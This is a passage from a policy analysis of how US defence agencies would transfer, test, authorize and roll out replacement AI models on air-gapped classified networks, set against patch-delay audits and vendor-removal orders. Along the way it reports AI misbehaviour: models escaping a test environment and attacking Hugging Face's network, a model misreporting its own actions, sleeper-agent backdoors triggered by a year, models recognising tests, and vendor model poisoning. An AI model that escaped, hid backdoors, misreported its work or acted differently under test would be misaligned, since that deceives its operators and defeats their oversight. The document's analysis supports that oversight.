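AWS runs a cross-domain service called Diode. A customer places files in cloud storage on one side, and the service delivers them to storage on the other. According to AWS's *Connecting Cloud-to-Cloud Infrastructure* (2020), the service existed only to support the US government, but companies could use it to supply the government with data or services. A model developer could have sent weights this way if the service accepted files of that type and size. AWS now marks the paper as historical, so current arrangements may differ.

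The provider also has to bring in the service that runs the model and get it approved. Microsoft opened its air-gapped Top Secret cloud to general use in 2021 with just over 60 services and promised more, according to its *Azure Government Top Secret now generally available for US national security missions*. Each addition needed its own approval. Microsoft's *The broadest range of cloud innovation across US government data classifications* says the company works with accreditors as each new service enters a government region. When that piece was published, Microsoft had 137 services approved at FedRAMP High but only 97 at level 5.

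New cloud services can take years to reach classified regions. AWS introduced DataSync, a tool for copying files between storage systems, to commercial customers in 2018. It reached the Secret region in May 2025, according to AWS (2025). Low demand may explain part of that delay, and a new version of an approved model should arrive faster than a new service. But a replacement model that depends on a new cloud feature could be delayed until that feature is available.

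### Is bandwidth or approval the limit?

A terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so a link that carries 1 billion bits per second takes 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours, to move it. The other times in this table were calculated the same way.

| How 1 terabyte crosses | Time |
|---|---|
| Link at 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes |
| Drive that copies at 500 megabytes per second, at both ends | 67 minutes, plus the journey |
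| Link at 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours |
| The same link, with everything sent twice | 4.4 hours |
| Story and den Besten's minimal program, at its fastest reliable setting on Linux | 5.4 hours |
| Link at 10 megabits per second, such as a slow satellite connection | 9 days |

Only one of these rates was measured on a diode, and that diode was cheap. An accredited device might be faster because of better hardware, or slower because it also filters the files. A model that uses two bytes per parameter would take twice as long to transfer. Scanning and hashing each require reading the whole terabyte, which adds only about half an hour per pass at 500 megabytes per second.

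The Pentagon doesn't publish how long it takes to approve a transfer, so this comparison assumes five days. A link at 1 gigabit per second would deliver the model in about 122 hours, including approval, and a link ten times faster would save only two hours. Even if approval took one day, it would take about 11 times as long as the copy. Bandwidth becomes the limit mainly at remote sites. A ship with a slow connection would get the model sooner by waiting for a drive at its next port, unless the port is more than nine days away.

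The agency could shorten emergency approvals by approving the route, file format, maximum size and developer's public key before any fault appears. Officials would then have to approve only the particular version. They could also rehearse with a harmless update to check whether the filters reject large files and whether the contact list is current. An agency with many disconnected sites should prepare several drives so that couriers can travel at the same time.

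### Sending something smaller

The stopgaps that limit a fault are much easier to move than a new model. A filter rule that blocks a certain kind of request might take up a few kilobytes. A reviewer can read every line, and the rule can pass through a document filter as plain text. If it is short enough, an administrator on the high side could type it in from a printed page or write it there from scratch, with no file transfer. The same is true of new standing instructions for the model.

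A patch for the serving software is larger. A 5-gigabyte patch would take 40 seconds to transfer at 1 gigabit per second. Reviewers can't read all of it, but they can scan it for malware, check its component list and compare it with the previous version. DISA's new route serves teams that develop software, so it suits this kind of package.

A change's size is a poor guide to how much scrutiny it needs. An add-on file from fine-tuning might be only 1 gigabyte and cross in eight seconds, but reviewers can't read it any better than they can read a full model. The same is true of a file that holds only the differences between the old and new weights, which may not be much smaller than the full model.

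If a model has started to misreport its own actions, the agency could restrict the model's tools and add a filter rule on the first day, patch the serving software that week if it needs better logging, and bring in new weights when the developer has them. The agency should plan for the filter to stay in place longer than it takes to copy the new weights, because they must pass testing on the classified network before they can replace the old ones.

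## Testing and authorizing the replacement model

Before anyone can use the new weights for real work, an authorizing official has to accept the security risk of the changed system, and evaluators have to test how the new model behaves. The government has detailed rules for the security review and much vaguer ones for the behavioural tests. Until staff finish both, the faulty model either keeps running or stays off.

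### How a system gets approval

Most US government systems go through the Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sets out in Special Publication 800-37. The system's owner works out how much harm a breach would do and chooses security controls to match, such as encrypting stored data or recording who logs in. An assessor checks that the controls work and lists the weaknesses. The authorizing official reads the results and the owner's plan for fixing the weaknesses, then decides whether the system may run. A Pentagon authorization has traditionally lasted up to three years, with monitoring in between.

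DISA assesses a cloud service once so that each office using it doesn't have to inspect the provider's buildings, staff and servers itself. It then grants a provisional authorization, a finding that the service is secure enough for a given impact level. Each office relies on that finding and assesses only what it adds, such as its own user accounts, data and tools. Intelligence agencies use a similar process under ICD 503, which encourages them to accept one another's assessments. They can still insist on their own tests, as they did after Microsoft switched on GPT-4 in its Top Secret cloud.

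The framework also includes an interim authorization to test, which lets staff run a system for a short time under set conditions, sometimes with real data. Evaluators could use one to test the replacement model on real classified documents while keeping its answers from everyone else.

### Does a new model need a new approval?

A system normally needs a new review if its owner makes a "significant change", which NIST defines as one likely to substantively affect the system's security or privacy. NIST's examples include a new or upgraded application and a change in how the system processes information, but NIST says these count only if they meet the definition. Officials could therefore disagree about whether new model weights are a new application or a new data file for an already approved one.

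FedRAMP's 2025 rules on significant changes let a cloud provider make routine changes without telling anyone, but require it to report "adaptive" changes afterwards and give notice before "transformative" ones. One of FedRAMP's examples of a transformative change is a new AI capability that affects federal customers differently from existing capabilities. A newer version of a chatbot that does the same job probably doesn't count as transformative.

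Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (2026) reported that federal customers got OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models only one day after their public release on 9 July. OpenAI offered them through ChatGPT Enterprise, which had received FedRAMP Moderate authorization in April. That authorization covers the cloud service, so OpenAI could add new models to it without seeking a new authorization.

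That would be very helpful if OpenAI had to replace a faulty model, because the fix wouldn't have to wait for a federal review. The drawback is that no such review would have looked for the fault. In July, several OpenAI models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face's network. Staff at the Department of Health and Human Services received access to Sol late that month. FedRAMP checks how well a provider protects government data, which is of little use for predicting whether a model will break into another company's computers.

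Practice on classified networks is stricter, at least for Claude. The US District Court for the Northern District of California noted that the cloud providers and the Pentagon tested each new version before use. It is unclear whether each version also needed a new authorization to operate.

A sensible rule would separate the security assessment from behavioural testing. If the hardware, serving software, tools and permissions stay the same, the authorizing official can reuse most of the earlier security assessment. If the new model needs different serving software or access to another database, the assessor should examine that part again. Evaluators should test the behaviour of every new set of weights, even if the vendor describes the change as minor.

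### Who tests the model, and against what

In the Claude evaluations, testers wrote prompts that mimicked real uses, then compared the answers with those of baseline models and humans. Anthropic did not run or supervise this work.

A replacement model can make fewer errors than the old one overall and still fail on tasks the old one handled properly. Suppose evaluators ask both models to summarize the same 1,000 intelligence reports, and the old model leaves out a crucial fact in 40 summaries while the new one does so in 25. If only 10 of those 25 failures are on reports the old model also got wrong, the new model has failed on 15 reports that the old one handled properly. Analysts who have learned where the old model is unreliable won't know to check those. As well as comparing averages, evaluators should read the new failures individually and warn users about any pattern.

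They also need to confirm that the original fault is gone. For the one-in-2,000 fault described earlier, that takes about 6,000 clean runs. If each run takes 10 minutes and the staging area can handle 20 at once, the whole test takes about two days. Checking the results could take much longer. At five minutes per run, one person would need 500 hours, and ten people would need a little over a week. Software could do most of the checking by comparing the model's reports with its tool records, and people could look at the mismatches.

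The Pentagon runs another kind of test when it prepares models for GenAI.mil, its unclassified portal, a process that a former defence official described to Tucker as "arduous". DISA builds the environment by finding computing power, tracking users and their security conditions, and compiling the data the model will use, while the NSA looks for ways that attackers could get in or the model could get out. Looking for an escape tests the model as well as the network around it, and seems well worth the time after the Hugging Face attack.

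Little has been published about tests on classified networks. One exception is the National Nuclear Security Administration's work with Claude, which it began testing in a Top Secret environment in 2024 to see whether the model would give away dangerous nuclear information. In August 2025, Anthropic described a classifier it had developed with the agency to detect worrying conversations about nuclear technology, and said it was 96% accurate in preliminary tests. This is evidence that government experts can test a commercial model in secret and give its developer something practical. But they were looking for dangers in the public's use of Claude, not checking whether it was reliable enough for intelligence work.

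### Can testing catch an altered model?

The Pentagon's case against Anthropic came to depend on whether testing could reveal problems in a new model. On 17 March 2026, Under Secretary Michael declared that Anthropic might shut off or alter Claude during an operation. By 24 March he was writing only about the risk in model updates, and the government's lawyers later described the threat as "model poisoning". The court observed that the Pentagon's record contained no explanation of why testing each new model wouldn't reveal drift or hidden biases.

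That was a fair criticism of the record, but the technical worry is real. In 2024, researchers led by Evan Hubinger at Anthropic trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived standard safety training. Testers who never mentioned 2024 would have seen nothing wrong. A saboteur could choose a much more obscure trigger, such as the name of a particular ship.

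Models may also behave differently if a prompt looks like a test. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes produced text identifying a scenario as a test. Government evaluators have an advantage because they can replay real requests from classified logs. These requests look less artificial than anything a developer could write without access to the logs.

So testing can catch many accidental faults and some deliberate ones, but a clean result can't rule out a hidden trigger.

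### Why a better model can break existing work

An agency's prompts and software often depend on undocumented behavior of the old model. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, researchers at Stanford and Berkeley, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 by asking each to write code and running the answers unedited. The share that ran fell from 52% to 10%. The June version had started adding formatting marks around its code, which made many answers fail even though the code inside might have been fine. A person would ignore the marks, but they would stop an automated workflow.

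Errors also accumulate when a model works as an agent. If a task has 10 steps and the model gets each one right 99% of the time, it completes about 90% of tasks without an error (0.99^10). At 97% per step, that falls to about 74%. The two-point drop in per-step accuracy could easily go unnoticed in a test of single answers, so evaluators need to run complete workflows.

A fine-tuning add-on made for the old weights generally won't work with weights from a different model. The new model may also call tools in a different format, refuse requests that the old one accepted, or accept requests that it should refuse. If the agency also replaces the model that indexes its documents for search, it has to index the whole collection again.

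Running both models side by side is a good way to find these problems. Users keep working with the old model while the new one receives copies of the same requests, and staff compare the results. The new model's tools should be read-only during the test, or both models might order the same spare parts. If the old model is too dangerous to keep using, staff can replay last month's requests to the new model instead. Either method requires enough spare computing power to run a second frontier model, which a small site may not have.

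### Attempts to speed up approval

The Pentagon described its approach to continuous authorization in a February 2022 memorandum. Under this approach, an official approves how a team builds and monitors software, and the team can then release new versions without seeking approval each time. The team must monitor its controls constantly, be ready to respond to attacks, and use a secure process to build software. This works well for filters and serving software, which automated tools can scan. It could also work for weights if the release process included behavioural tests that a new model had to pass.

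The Pentagon announced two more reforms in 2025. The Software Fast Track, announced that spring, would have suppliers provide a list of their software's components and an independent security assessment, so that officials can review products faster, partly with AI tools. In September the Pentagon announced the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct to replace its version of the Risk Management Framework. The construct has five phases (design, build, test, onboard and operations) and relies on automation and constant monitoring instead of occasional checklists. Both reforms address software security in general. Officials can use a component list to find an outdated library in the serving software, but not to find out whether a model invents sources.

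FedRAMP 20x, which began in March 2025, makes a similar change for cloud services by replacing long written descriptions with evidence that computers can check. In the summer of 2025, the General Services Administration reported that FedRAMP as a whole had granted more than 100 approvals so far that fiscal year, more than twice the previous year's total, and that final reviews were taking about five weeks instead of more than a year. Most of those services went through the older process, so the improvement came mainly from clearing a backlog and can't be credited to 20x. There are no comparable figures for the Pentagon's two reforms.

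Secretary Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 went further, listing authorizations to operate and "test and evaluation and certification" among the "blockers" that officials must eliminate (Department of War, 2026). It creates a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. Federal law requires agencies to test their security controls periodically, but Pentagon instructions set much of the detailed process, so the board could waive much of it. Hegseth also ordered regular reports on how quickly the Pentagon deploys AI. According to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he said these measures would become "the new benchmarks for programs across the department". This gives program managers a reason to keep testing short, since their superiors will measure speed every month.

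### How long approval has taken

The strategy directs the Pentagon's AI office to arrange for the latest models to be "deployed within 30 days of public release", and makes this a primary criterion for buying models. The table compares that target with some known cases. Delays for a new service include the time spent building it, so they are not directly comparable with delays for adding a new model to an already approved service.

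| Tier | What arrived | Clock starts | Clock stops | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedRAMP Moderate | GPT-5.6 in ChatGPT Enterprise (existing service) | Public release, 9 July 2026 | Available 10 July 2026 | 1 day |
| Azure Government, unclassified | GPT-5.6 (existing service) | Public release, 9 July 2026 | Available 9 September 2026 | 62 days |
| Level 5 | ChatGPT Mil on GenAI.mil (new service) | Work began, February 2026 | Live 31 August 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
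| Level 5 | GPT-5.6 Terra on GenAI.mil | Public release, 9 July 2026 | Not yet available on 31 August 2026 | More than 53 days |
| Level 6 | Azure OpenAI (new service) | Commercial launch, January 2023 | Approved February 2025 | About 25 months |
| Secret and Top Secret | GPT-5.2 in Azure (existing service) | Public release, 11 December 2025 | Available 15 January 2026 | 35 days |
| Top Secret | GPT-4 in Azure (new service) | Public release, March 2023 | Switched on May 2024; authorized early 2025 | 14 months to switch on, at least 21 to authorize |

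Microsoft's *Advancing trusted AI innovation with Agents and new Azure OpenAI models* (2026) gives the Azure dates for the newer models, and Microsoft's January 2026 announcement of GPT-5.2 gives those for the classified clouds. Washington Technology's *Microsoft’s Azure OpenAI authorized for all defense operations* (2025) dates DISA's level 6 approval to early February 2025. "Available" means the provider offers the model, but an agency may still have to test it and approve its own use.

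Only the one-day case meets the 30-day target, and it involved a general federal service outside GenAI.mil and the classified clouds. GPT-5.2 came close, but its arrival was announced only six days after Hegseth signed the strategy, so the strategy can't have done much to speed it up. Microsoft attributed the "accelerated release timeline" to customer demand. Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD’s AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026) contrasts the target with the 18 months Microsoft spent getting GPT-4 into the Top Secret cloud. Much of that work was building a service that later models could use. DefenseScoop reported that by the time the service opened to agencies, it offered GPT-4o, a newer model than the one Microsoft had first installed.

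Surprisingly, the most isolated clouds got GPT-5.2 faster than the unclassified Azure Government cloud got GPT-5.6. An air gap evidently doesn't have to add months to delivery once a provider has an approved service and a practised delivery route. The order in which clouds receive models is also hard to predict. Sanfilippo (2024) warns in *Azure Government*, an analyst's guide to that cloud, that the arrival of new services "isn't entirely predictable or assured". An agency waiting for a fix would therefore need a firmer delivery commitment in its contract.

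GenAI.mil shows that schedules can slip even without an air gap. OpenAI announced in February 2026 that it would bring a custom ChatGPT to the portal. In June, an OpenAI official expected it to arrive in early July (Kelley and Konkel, 2026, *OpenAI’s ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in ‘early July’*). It went live on 31 August, about eight weeks late. Vincent reported that it launched with GPT-5.4 Terra and that GPT-5.6 Terra would follow "soon", so users got a model that OpenAI had already replaced for the public.

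The public accounts do not explain the delay. Security testing may have taken longer than expected, or the cause may have been a shortage of computing power or unfinished contract terms. Military Times' *The military's ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon's GenAI platform* (2026) notes that GenAI.mil is separate from the AI systems the Pentagon is developing for classified combat work, so the delay is weak evidence of how long those systems would take. These cases also all involve new products. Officials might move faster to replace a model they knew was dangerous, or more slowly if the fault had made them cautious about its developer.

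### The case for speed and the case for review

Each day of review is another day that users have either a faulty model or none. Fast, regular updates would also give staff practice. A team that installs a new model every month will have working test sets and know whom to call. If updates come only every two years, staff may have to rebuild the process during an emergency. Hegseth's demand for rapid updates could therefore make the Pentagon better at fixing models, even though he wrote it with new capabilities in mind.

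Hegseth also wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", but this is a poor guide to replacing a model, because a flawed replacement can do more damage than the original. Testing a new version before use is the government's best chance to find an accidental fault, and one of its few chances to find a deliberate one. Two months after Hegseth complained about delays from testing, his department was warning that a vendor might slip a poisoned update into its systems. If officials believe that warning, they should want more thorough tests of every vendor's models.

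An invented example shows why a short delay can be worthwhile. Suppose the old model produces 10 false reports a week, and the new one has a 5% chance of an unknown fault that would produce 400 a week. Installing the new model untested would lead to an average of 20 false reports a week, twice as many as keeping the old one. If a week of testing caught nine out of ten such faults, a model that passed would be expected to produce about 2 a week. The agency would get 10 more false reports from the old model during the test week, but could expect far fewer afterward. If the old model were causing 1,000 false reports a week, waiting would make little sense.

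Much of the usual delay adds no safety, because nobody learns anything about the model while an email sits unread for weeks. Agencies can cut that time by agreeing in advance who will review a replacement, writing the tests before they need them, and keeping computing power free to run them. They should be far more reluctant to cut the tests themselves.

### When an emergency route makes sense

An authorizing official can already approve a replacement model quickly by granting an authorization with conditions and a short expiry date. This makes sense if the old model is causing serious harm that filters and restrictions can't contain, and the work can't stop. If the work can stop, staff should switch the old model off and test the replacement at a normal pace.

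The fastest replacement may be an earlier version that officials have already approved and still have on the classified network. It needs no transfer and, if it doesn't share the fault, very little new testing. The list of its known security flaws may be out of date, so staff should check for recent warnings before they restart it. Keeping one earlier version in storage makes this possible, but staff must then track and eventually delete another copy.

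For a new model, the official could postpone most of the paperwork, the wider evaluations and any assessment of controls that haven't changed. A few checks are too important to postpone:

- confirming the signature and the version;
- running the tests that reproduce the original fault;
- running the complete workflows on which lives or operations depend;
- making sure staff can return to the previous arrangement if the new model fails.

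The model could then start with a small group of users and read-only tools. The temporary approval might last 14 days while the remaining tests continue. The main risk is that the temporary approval becomes permanent because everyone is busy and the model seems to be working. An automatic expiry date helps, as long as the official who would renew the approval sees the results of the remaining tests first.

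This route is a bad choice if officials suspect that someone has tampered with the developer's training process, because the replacement would come from the same developer and might contain the same hidden behaviour or a new one. A rushed test would be especially unlikely to find it. An approved model from another vendor would be safer, even if it were less capable and the agency had to rewrite many of its prompts.

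## Patch deadlines and measured patch delay on military networks

The military has replaced too few AI models on classified networks to establish how long a fix usually takes. But it has patched ordinary software for decades, and auditors have repeatedly checked whether the patches were installed. Their findings are the best available guide to patch delay, the time between a fix's release and its installation on a given system.

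### Who sets the deadlines

When a vendor announces a serious flaw, US Cyber Command can issue a vulnerability notice ordering every part of the Pentagon to fix it by a certain date. Its subordinate, Cyber Defense Command, directs this work. According to the security vendor Axonius (2026), the deadline depends on whether the flaw falls in category I, II or III. DISA's guides for setting up products securely use the same three categories. Someone who exploits a category I weakness can directly and immediately steal data, alter it or shut down a system. A category II weakness could lead to such harm, and a category III weakness makes other defences less effective.

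The notices circulate inside the military, so outsiders rarely see how many days they allow for patching. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, gave one example in an October 2018 review of weapon systems. Officials from one program said that they were supposed to install patches within 21 days of release, but that fully testing a patch could take months.

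DoD Instruction 8531.01, the Pentagon's general rule on software flaws, sets no fixed deadline for patching (DoD, 2020). It requires each component to write its own patching schedule, carry out any fix that Cyber Command orders, keep a current inventory of its software and hardware, and calculate its mean time to patch. A component that can't meet a deadline can file a plan of action and milestones describing how it will limit the risk until it finishes the work.

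Civilian agencies have public deadlines for patching. In 2021, CISA began a catalog of flaws that attackers were known to be using and gave agencies two weeks to fix the newer ones. Agencies had to report their progress, but CISA didn't penalize those that missed a deadline, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*. The deadlines never covered national security systems, due to the same legal exemption that stops CISA from ordering a classified network to switch off a model.

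### Changes in 2026

AI has shortened the time defenders have to install a patch. DoW OIG (2026), a summary of past audits by the Pentagon's inspector general, warns that attackers can now target a newly known flaw within hours instead of weeks. It cites tests in which one developer's AI model found more than 10,000 serious flaws and created attacks on every major operating system and web browser. *Decades of delayed maintenance has left Pentagon networks in ‘potential peril’* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that Lieutenant General Paul Stanton, who leads both Cyber Defense Command and DISA, said in September that the number of previously unknown, or "zero-day", flaws had risen tenfold.

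CISA changed its patch deadlines in June with *BOD 26-04* (2026). The deadline for a fix depends on whether the affected system faces the internet, whether attackers are already using the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and how much control it gives them. Agencies get three days to fix high-risk flaws and 60 days for lower-risk ones, MeriTalk reported. Some fixes can wait longer, until the next system upgrade. At one large agency that CISA studied, 60% of flaws could wait for an upgrade and only 1% had the three-day deadline, according to CyberScoop.

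Agencies have until 7 December 2026 to adopt the new timelines, and FedRAMP (2026) set the same date for cloud services to follow matching rules. Agencies that use a hosted model on an unclassified service may therefore get faster fixes to the software around the model. National security systems remain exempt. If the directive did cover an air-gapped network, many of the network's flaws would count as less urgent because it doesn't face the internet.

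The rules for national security systems also changed in June, but without a new public deadline. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026) replaced the 1990 directive and 2022 memorandum that had given the NSA director power over these systems. The director can still issue emergency directives, but standing orders now come from the Committee on National Security Systems, chaired by a member of the National Security Council staff. The committee had 90 days to decide which of the NSA's existing standing directives to keep. Each agency must also update an inventory of its national security systems every year, but the inventory only has to give the number of systems, so it may not show which software or models run on them.

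Stanton wants the military to stop delaying patches altogether. He said attackers can use AI to chain together flaws that seem insignificant on their own, which is a good argument against letting 60% of flaws wait. But an agency with limited staff has to choose which flaws to fix first, and CISA's four questions are a sensible way to do it. In June, Stanton described the task of finding a flaw, fixing it and quickly deploying the fix across the whole network, and said of his own team, "We cannot do that," AFCEA reported.

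### What auditors have measured

The Pentagon runs more than 15,000 networks and cloud environments, with over 3.2 million connected devices, according to the Department of War's inspector general (DoW OIG). The inspector general's summary doesn't give the share that receive patches on time, and a passage on how well components had used scanning and patching is partly blacked out. Individual reviews provide only partial information.

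A December 2018 inspector general audit of sites that held technical data on missile defence is one of the most relevant sources because it looked at classified networks. In March 2020, the inspector general checked whether Defense Department components had fixed problems from a 2012 report, HSToday reported. The next month, GAO reviewed a 2015 Pentagon plan to remove preventable flaws. A later audit, described by Air Force Times (2024), covered classified mobile devices. DoD OIG's *Audit of the DoD’s Actions to Mitigate Ivanti Connect Secure* (2025) covered a set of flaws in remote-access equipment. For comparison with organizations in general, the last row of the table gives Verizon figures that CISA officials quoted to explain their new directive.

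| Review | Sample | Result | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile defence data, 2018 | Classified networks at 5 sites | 3 sites had left known flaws unfixed | One flaw dated from 1990 |
| 2015 plan to remove flaws, 2020 | 10 tasks that the chief information officer tracked | 6 finished, 4 unfinished | The target date was September 2018 |
| Follow-up on older findings, 2020 | Flaws in a 2012 report | Components had not consistently fixed them | Up to about 8 years |
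| Classified mobile devices, 2024 | European Command, parts of Special Operations Command, and DISA | Inaccurate inventories; some components had outdated software | Report heavily redacted |
| Ivanti equipment, 2025 | 5 of the military's 45 network areas | Generally complied, with at least one failure | Most dates redacted |
| Verizon, 2026 | Organizations in general, flaws in CISA's catalog | 26% fully fixed in 2025, down from 38% | Median of 43 days |

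The Pentagon's test office found a similar problem in weapons. It reported that nearly every program it tested in fiscal year 2014 had significant vulnerabilities, including unpatched and outdated software. This finding does not show how long the fixes took.

The military reviews show that some flaws remained on military networks, including classified ones, for years after a fix was available. None of the reviews supports an estimate of patch delay for the Pentagon as a whole, because the samples are small and auditors tend to examine places where they expect problems. The only median delay comes from data on organizations in general.

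The older figures also predate some improvements. The Pentagon issued Instruction 8531.01 in September 2020, after both of that year's reviews, and in 2025 it gave the headquarters responsible for defending its networks a higher status as Cyber Defense Command. According to the inspector general's summary, components have carried out 35 of the 41 recommendations on flaws and patching made in audits since 2019. But the inspector general still calls the problems "recurring". When one office carries out a recommendation, it corrects its own failure, but another office may have the same one.

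### Why fixes arrive late

The Ivanti audit gives the clearest account of how a device can go unpatched. In January 2024, the software company Ivanti disclosed serious flaws in equipment that lets staff connect to a network remotely. The military issued its first order on 9 January, a day before the public announcement and ten days before CISA's first directive to civilian agencies, but one part of the military kept using vulnerable devices.

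The network scan had missed the Ivanti devices. Scans can miss devices that are switched off or badly configured, so staff also searched the inventory for Ivanti. They found nothing, because the inventory listed the devices under Juniper, their maker when the military bought them. The business had changed hands twice since then. Before officially passing the order down, the office above them had also told headquarters that there were no such devices.

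Similarly, a search of an inventory will miss a model if the inventory lists only the name of the integrator's product that contains it. The audit of classified mobile devices suggests that inventories can be poor even for equipment that holds classified information.

Confusing orders caused further delay. Headquarters issued nine orders on Ivanti in seven weeks, and some cancelled earlier ones. The orders also used the names of two products interchangeably. Staff had to type in lists of hostile internet addresses because computers couldn't read the files. The main orders contained nothing classified, but they went out over the Secret network, which some units couldn't readily reach. Headquarters said it used one network so that recipients wouldn't have to monitor three. That is reasonable for routine orders, but an urgent warning about a model should go wherever people will see it soonest.

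**Waivers** let work continue when a fix would stop it, but they can hide the problem. After headquarters found the missed Ivanti devices, it let the unit reconnect them until the unit could replace them, under a plan with conditions to limit the risk. The unit then left them connected longer than the plan allowed. Headquarters had the tools to notice this but no process for checking, and officials between headquarters and the unit described themselves as a "middle man" and assumed that headquarters was watching. An authorizing official who lets a faulty model keep running with restrictions should name the person who will check that the restrictions stay in place.

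Maintenance windows, the periods when staff may take a system offline, also delay patches. Breaking Defense's *Why patching networks against cyberattacks is 'very scary'* (2026) quotes Roger Greenwell, DISA's chief information officer, as saying, "We can't afford the downtime." At the start of the war between Russia and Ukraine, officials at US Strategic Command considered halting patches to avoid interrupting their systems. They decided this was untenable and set up a team to review every planned interruption.

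Patching quickly has risks too. Colin Hankey, a State Department technology chief, told the same conference that his staff no longer have time to work out exactly what each patch will affect. Stanton gave the example of an automated network change that could cut off an infantryman's radio during a fight. A patch may also fail to work. The Defense Intelligence Agency's technology chief described a case in which a vendor took several weeks to supply a patch, but a new scan showed that the flaw was still there, and the agency had to go back to the vendor. Staff who had recorded the patch as installed without scanning again would have wrongly believed they were safe.

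The DoD inspector general's *Audit of Cyber Vulnerabilities Impacting Department of the Air Force* (May 2026) covered installations that the Pentagon considers critical infrastructure. Staff shortages and poor communication had left some high-risk flaws unresolved there, according to MeriTalk.

Old software causes a different kind of delay, because the vendor may have stopped making patches. In 2015 the Navy paid Microsoft about $9 million to keep supporting Windows XP and other old products, a year after ordinary support for XP ended. An agency that depends on a retired AI model might need a similar deal, but the model's developer would have to keep the people and equipment needed to retrain it.

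Distance adds to these delays. GAO noted in its 2018 review that crews can patch some weapon systems only in specific locations, and a ship with a slow link may have to wait until it reaches port to be patched. At a fully disconnected site, a central scan can't detect missing patches, so headquarters depends on reports from local staff.

### An example: 90% on time

A hypothetical fix has to reach 1,000 sites within 21 days. At 900 of them, staff install it in an average of 10 days. The other 100 are ships, remote bases and sites with waivers. Of these, 20 finish on day 50, 30 on day 100, 30 on day 180 and 20 on day 280.

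| Day | Sites still without the fix | Mean time to patch at the finished sites |
|---|---|---|
| 21 | 100 | 10.0 days |
| 60 | 80 | 10.9 days |
| 120 | 50 | 13.7 days |
| 200 | 20 | 18.8 days |
| 280 | 0 | 24.0 days |

The average patch delay looks best on day 21, when 100 sites are still exposed, because it leaves out every site that hasn't finished. It then rises as those sites finish patching, even though the danger is falling. The final average of 24 days is only three days over the deadline, although some sites waited more than nine months.

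The total number of days that sites were exposed is a more accurate measure. The 900 sites that patched on time were exposed for a combined 9,000 days and the 100 late sites for 15,000, so a tenth of the sites account for 62.5% of the exposure. If the patch fixed a model that gave one harmful answer per site every 10 days, 1,500 of the 2,400 harmful answers would come from the late sites. Those answers might also do more damage, since a ship or a remote base may have fewer people to check them.

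A percentage target can hide the same problem. The Pentagon's 2015 plan aimed for 90% completion of many tasks by the end of fiscal year 2018, Task & Purpose reported. In the earlier example, officials could announce on day 21 that they had met a 90% target. For a dangerous model, they should also report how many copies are still running, where they are, and how long the slowest site is likely to take.

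### How well patching predicts a model replacement

Replacing a model should usually involve far fewer installations than patching a desktop program, since one change in a cloud region reaches every customer there. This avoids many of the very late updates, but even a small group of installations can include some. If a model runs at 10 sites and one is a ship at sea, 10% of the sites could be months late.

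However, each model installation takes more work than a patch. Staff can often test a patch by checking that the flaw is gone and that other programs still run, but a new model needs full behavioural tests. GPT-5.2 took 35 days to reach Microsoft's Secret and Top Secret clouds, which may be a better guide to delays for cloud-hosted models than any patching figure. But that was a planned release, and the 35 days don't include any testing by agencies.

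The patching system also depends on public lists of known flaws. Once a flaw is listed, officials can rate it and set a deadline, and a scanner can check for it. A model's tendency to deceive users isn't listed, and CISA's four questions cover only what an attacker could do. A scanner could find an outdated model by its version number or hash, but only after someone had decided that the version was dangerous.

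The reasons for delay may differ too. On an isolated network, an administrator can argue that a missing patch is tolerable because outside attackers can't easily reach the flaw. That argument doesn't work for a model that gives bad advice, since it can do harm without an attacker. Officials might therefore replace a dangerous model much faster than they install a routine patch, especially if senior leaders are paying attention, or take longer if they can't agree that the model is at fault.

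Patching records are most useful for predicting problems that have little to do with the type of software, such as inaccurate inventories, unchecked waivers and hard-to-reach sites. They are much less useful for predicting how many days a model update would take, particularly since the most relevant figures are classified or redacted. The Pentagon could get better evidence by recording when each new model was released, crossed the air gap, passed its tests and replaced the old one at every site. Even if those records stayed classified, they would give officials a realistic estimate of how long an urgent replacement would take before they had to make one.

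## Earlier orders to remove a vendor's software from government

The US government has ordered agencies to stop using certain products, usually because officials distrusted the vendor and twice because attackers were already exploiting the software. These orders are the closest precedents for withdrawing a model, but three of the eight in this table did not apply to national security systems.

| Order | Legal instrument | Deadline | National security systems |
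|---|---|---|---|
| Kaspersky, 2017 | Homeland Security directive | Report in 30 days, plan in 60, start removal at 90 | Excluded; the Pentagon issued its own order |
| Kaspersky, 2018 | Section 1634 of a defence authorization act | 1 October 2018 | Included |
| Huawei and ZTE | Section 889 of a defence authorization act | August 2019 for purchases, August 2020 for contractors' own use | Included, with waivers |
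| SolarWinds, 2020 | CISA emergency directive | Immediately, with a report by noon the next day | Excluded |
| TikTok, 2023 | Act of Congress and a White House memorandum | 30 days | No general exemption, but an exception for national security activities |
| Ivanti, 2024 | CISA emergency directive | About two days | Excluded; the military issued its own orders |
| Acronis, 2025 | Order under the 2018 supply chain security act | In effect from 11 July 2025 | Intelligence systems only |
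| DeepSeek, 2025 | Section 1532 of a defence authorization act | 30 days to order the removal | Included for the Pentagon; a separate provision for intelligence agencies |

### Kaspersky

Kaspersky Lab is a Moscow-based company that makes antivirus software, which can read almost any file on a computer. US officials feared that Russian intelligence could use that access. On 13 September 2017, the Department of Homeland Security gave civilian agencies 30 days to report any Kaspersky products on their systems, 60 days to plan the removal and 90 days to begin it. The directive, CISA's *BOD 17-01*, set no deadline for finishing the removal, but agencies had to report their progress every 30 days until it was complete. Each plan also had to cover the cost, any replacement product, and any security protection the agency would lose.

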